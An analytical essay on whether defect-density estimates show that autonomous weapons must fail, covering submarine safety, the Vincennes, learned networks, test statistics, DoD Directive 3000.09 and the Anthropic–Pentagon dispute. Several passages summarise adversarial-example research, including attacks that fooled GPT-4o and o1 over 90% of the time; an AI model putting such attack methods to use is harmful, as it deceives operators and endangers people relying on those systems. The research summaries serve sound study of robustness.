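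The record of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, is harder to attribute to luck. At the earlier rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 18 more submarines between 1963 and 2018. It lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under the programme. Scharre overlooks this loss when he writes that the Navy had gone more than half a century without losing a submarine. The comparison with the earlier rate somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's success, because the earlier losses include primitive boats from the First World War era. The programme also deals mainly with keeping water out of the hull and getting a flooding submarine back to the surface. Inspectors can't check every state of a complex program the way they can check a valve against a drawing. SUBSAFE is therefore weak evidence about software, though it is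 good evidence against the general view that accidents with hazardous technology are inevitable.

Ding makes a different argument against inevitability, blaming the way armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, the military fixes its requirements, a contractor builds the software, and its operators try it only near the end. By then, confusing displays are expensive to change, and developers have missed the chance to learn how crews will use the system. Even known problems may remain. He says the Dhahran failure was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix.

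His account of the Vincennes is persuasive. Aegis had correctly reported that the airliner was climbing, but the crew thought it was descending towards them. The display didn't show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times during a battle. Matt Jaffe, one of the contractor's engineers, had served on ships with similar systems. In the 1970s he pressed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting lasting a few hours.

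Ding's positive example is weaker. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software that its own developers had built by repeatedly testing it with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. But this was a single 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that failure would have had different consequences than in his other cases. He also thinks that constant updating may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

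More seriously, Ding chose three accidents and one success, so his cases can't show how often waterfall development leads to accidents. Aegis was developed that way, and after 1988 it went nearly thirty years without another accident like the one involving the Vincennes. The Navy refined the software in that time, but it also changed how crews trained and operated, which suggests that good operators can make up for some bad procurement. Ding does show that people could have prevented several accidents that look inevitable in hindsight. It is much less clear that people could prevent nearly all accidents, especially in a war, when an enemy is looking for problems that the developers and users missed.

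## Whether the measure applies to learned neural networks

Programmers wrote the rules that the Patriot, the space shuttle and the F-22 followed. Many newer systems for recognising objects instead use a learned network, which is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to data. To build one that recognises tanks, developers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. In 2016 Scharre described autonomous weapons as choosing targets by "pre-programmed criteria written by humans", but a weapon that relies on a learned network has no such criteria in which to count mistakes.

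### Why lines and weights both fail

Andrej Karpathy's open-source program nanoGPT defines and trains a copy of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, in about 600 lines. At 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, the program would contain 9 to 30 errors. Changing a few settings produces a network with more than 1.5 billion weights, but the estimate stays the same because the number of lines doesn't change.

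Counting each weight as a line of code gives 1.9 to 6.2 million errors for the smaller network, but this estimate is no better. A single weight can't be wrong in the way a line of code can, because no specification defines its correct value as one defines what a program should do at a given line. A weight also has no meaning apart from the others.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks of the same size can have very different error rates. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights to sort small pictures into ten categories. When trained with correct labels, it classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. When trained with random labels, it learned the training pictures perfectly but classified only about 10% of new ones correctly, the same as guessing. The error rate rose from about 14%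 to 90% with no change in the code or the number of weights. Random labels are an extreme case, but when the researchers mixed correct and random labels, the network also got worse as the share of random labels grew.

Jones objected that line counts penalise compact programming languages, but his alternative, function points, doesn't help here. The good and bad versions of Zhang's network do the same job for the user, so they would have the same number of function points.

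A programmer who finds a faulty line can change it and read the lines around it, but developers usually correct a network by training it further or training a new version, which shifts many weights at once and can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Sijie Yan and colleagues call these new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), and they occur even when the new version is more accurate overall. Fixes to ordinary software also introduce defects, as Adams found at IBM, but the developers can see what they changed.

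### The ordinary code around the network

A weapon with a learned network still contains a lot of conventional software. Programmers write the code that reads the sensors, prepares the images, trains the network, handles communications and fires the weapon. Defect density applies to this code just as it does to any other program. For example, a single defect in one line of the code that prepares images could swap red and blue, causing an otherwise accurate network to give wrong answers.

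Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues classified faults of this kind in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020). They examined 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their five main groups are faults in the network's design, the format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to other software. Training, the largest group, includes poor data as well as mistakes in code. They also surveyed 21 other developers, and for 13 of the 15 categories, at least half had encountered the faults.

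People make identifiable mistakes when they build networks, and someone could count them. But the study only catalogues these mistakes and gives no measure of size to divide by, so it can't supply a defect density. A network can also misclassify a picture when nobody has made any of these mistakes.

### Scharre's separate argument about networks

Scharre doesn't extend his error rates to neural networks. His 2016 report treats them as a harder problem than complex rule-based code, because even the designers may not understand how a network reaches its answers. Chapter 11 of *Army of None* is devoted to them, and Scharre describes them as effectively a "black box".

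His main example comes from Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They started with random images, altered them repeatedly and kept the versions that a network most confidently assigned to some category. To people, the resulting images looked like static or wavy lines, but the network labelled them as animals and everyday objects with over 99.6% confidence. The researchers then added such images to the training data under a separate label. This made a network trained on photographs much harder to fool, but they could still fool one trained on handwritten digits.

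Scharre accepted that "some mistakes are inevitable", but he was troubled that the network made mistakes no person would make. An operator who can't predict when a weapon will go wrong can't keep it out of those situations. This is a better argument than the one from error rates because it bears directly on whether people can control the weapon, though it doesn't show that the mistakes are common. Nguyen and his colleagues had to search for their images, and a weapon is unlikely to come across one by chance.

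Scharre also draws on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. In a 2017 report on AI for the Defense Department, JASON doubted that existing methods of verifying software would work on deep networks, and called this a potential roadblock to using them, especially in lethal systems. There has been some progress on small networks. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. But the networks' inputs were a few quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state exactly what each network should do. Nobody can define a tank that exactly in terms of pixels, and without such a definition it is impossible to prove that a network identifies tanks correctly.

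In 2018 Scharre concluded that these weaknesses would make it irresponsible to use deep networks to choose targets autonomously. The networks have changed a lot since then, and tests from 2025 show mixed results.

The case that networks handle unfamiliar conditions worse than people do has weakened. Fanfei Li and colleagues built *LAION-C* (2025), a set of images with six kinds of distortion designed to be unlike anything in the huge collections that current models learn from. Many models, including GPT-4o, found the distortions hard, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. The models' mistakes may still differ from human ones.

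Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate attacks in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They made small changes to pictures so that publicly available models would confuse them with a chosen target picture. They then showed the altered pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, whose internals they could not access, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. An enemy might therefore be able to prepare an attack without capturing a weapon or stealing its weights, and any attack that works on one copy should work on the whole fleet.

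OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the researchers altered image files, which is easier than repainting a vehicle to fool a moving camera in changing light. Still, Scharre's verdict is more convincing when an enemy is trying to fool the network than when the problem is bad weather.

### Measuring the error rate directly

The obvious replacement for defect density is the network's error rate, found by testing the network and counting its wrong answers. Scharre's error rate counts defects in code, while a network's error rate counts failures, which is much closer to what a commander needs to know.

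Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no errors.

1. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000.
2. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), which is about 0.001.
3. With any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one error more than 95% of the time. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

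A limit of 0.1% still allows up to 10 errors, on average, in 10,000 engagements. For small rates, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials run without an error, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Suppose a new system had to do no worse than the Patriot, which mistakenly shot down one aircraft per 20,500 sorties in 2003. If each sortie counts as one chance to make that mistake, testers would need about 61,000 trials without a mistaken shootdown.

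Independent trials are also hard to collect. Three thousand video frames of the same parked tank are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Retraining changes the network, so strictly the count starts again. The labels used for scoring can also be wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 6% of the labels in a standard test set of photographs were mistaken. Confirming an error rate of 0.1% would require much more accurate labels.

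Above all, the trials have to resemble combat, because the calculation assumes that testers draw their cases from the same conditions the weapon will meet. An enemy will try to create conditions that the testers didn't cover. Running more trials doesn't fix this, since a million trials without a failure in a desert reveal very little about how the weapon will perform in a snow-covered forest, or against an opponent who has learned to disguise an ambulance as a tank.

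### Neuron coverage

Another approach borrows from conventional testing, where engineers check how much of a program their tests have run. Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for networks in *DeepXplore* (2017) called neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates above a set level. They wanted a new measure because ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each network they tried, but activated no more than about a third of its neurons.

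In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage helps find more failures by adding higher coverage as a goal of existing attack methods. The resulting test sets found fewer failures. They also contained images that looked less natural, and pushed the network towards some answers more than others. Zenan Li and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). With natural images, they found no strong link between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network got wrong.

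A high coverage figure is no reason to trust a weapon. Activating a neuron once shows very little about how it behaves in combination with the others, and the network's output depends on those combinations. These experiments don't rule out a better measure of what goes on inside a network.

### Whether some error is inevitable anyway

Even if counting defects can't show that a network must go wrong, a mathematical proof might. Ali Shafahi and colleagues tried to provide one in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019). An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a different answer. One of their theorems treats an image made up of n numbers, each between 0 and 1, as a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each category.

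The theorem assumes that a category's images are spread over the cube with a density that never exceeds U times the density of a completely even spread. It also assumes that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to that category. Then, for a random image from the category, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already, or would change its answer after a change of size ε or less, is at least

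1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where ε is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. The reason is geometric. In a cube with many dimensions, a region that fills at least half of the volume comes very close to almost every point outside it. The result covers every possible classifier, so better training can't get around it.

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. A change of size 3, spread evenly, would alter each number by less than 1% of its range, which people would hardly notice. If U were 1, the formula would give a probability above 99.999999999%. So if real images were spread evenly over the cube, almost all of them would be vulnerable.

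Almost every point in the cube looks like static, and photographs of tanks occupy a tiny part of it, so U may be enormous. If U were 10^1000, an invented but not absurd figure, the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 27, equivalent to changing each number by about 7% of its range. Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal make this reply in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They prove that whether a robust classifier can exist depends on how tightly the data are concentrated in small parts of the space, and they point out that people are fairly robust at visual tasks. Shafahi and his colleagues also accept that the limits depend on the data and on the kind of change an attacker can make.

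The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a target-recognition network must be easy to fool. It is still unknown whether a good, robust network exists for this job, and even if one does, researchers may not know how to train it.

A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on geometry, is that a sensor sometimes doesn't record enough to tell two things apart. If both sides use the same model of radar, and 10 of every 1,000 identical signals come from friendly sets, a weapon that attacks whenever it detects that signal will be wrong 10 times in 1,000, however good its software is. A person with only the same signal would do no better. The weapon can avoid these mistakes by holding fire, but then it also ignores 990 hostile radars. Some error is inevitable for any weapon that acts on ambiguous evidence, but its designers can choose how much ambiguity to accept, or add another sensor.

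### How officials and developers argue about reliability

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons has never depended on a count of defects. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, from the group Scharre led, listed "software coding errors" as one of several causes of failure.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. Together with training and operating procedures, these must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The policy section doesn't set a numerical threshold for this confidence. Weapons that use AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and the services must test changes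 they make after initial operational testing.

One clause of the directive fits the distinction between a network and the code around it by making a senior official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the directive asks for testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability within defined uses. It also calls for research into minimum reliability thresholds and new testing methods. The policy is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, deciding how much evidence is enough for a learned network, to later guidance.

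The wording may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The GAO surveyed military AI projects, including weapons for recognising targets, and found in an October report that projects didn't always follow the department's existing guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

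Reliability was also at issue in a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to improve reliability.

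The Pentagon's answer was mostly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, had posted earlier that day that it did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (NOTUS, *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*). He added that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). SecurityWeek quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, as saying the company had offered exceptions for particular cases, such as drone swarms, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years.

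The Pentagon then barred Anthropic from military contracts as a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the ban 2–1 in September. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the company asked for a rehearing on October 13.

Amodei's statement is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, because it gives no error rate and no level of reliability that would change his mind. Still, it goes against the company's commercial interest and comes from people who know the models well. It covers only frontier models, which are general-purpose systems. A small network trained to recognise one type of radar might be either more or less reliable at that job, and its developers would have to test it to find out.
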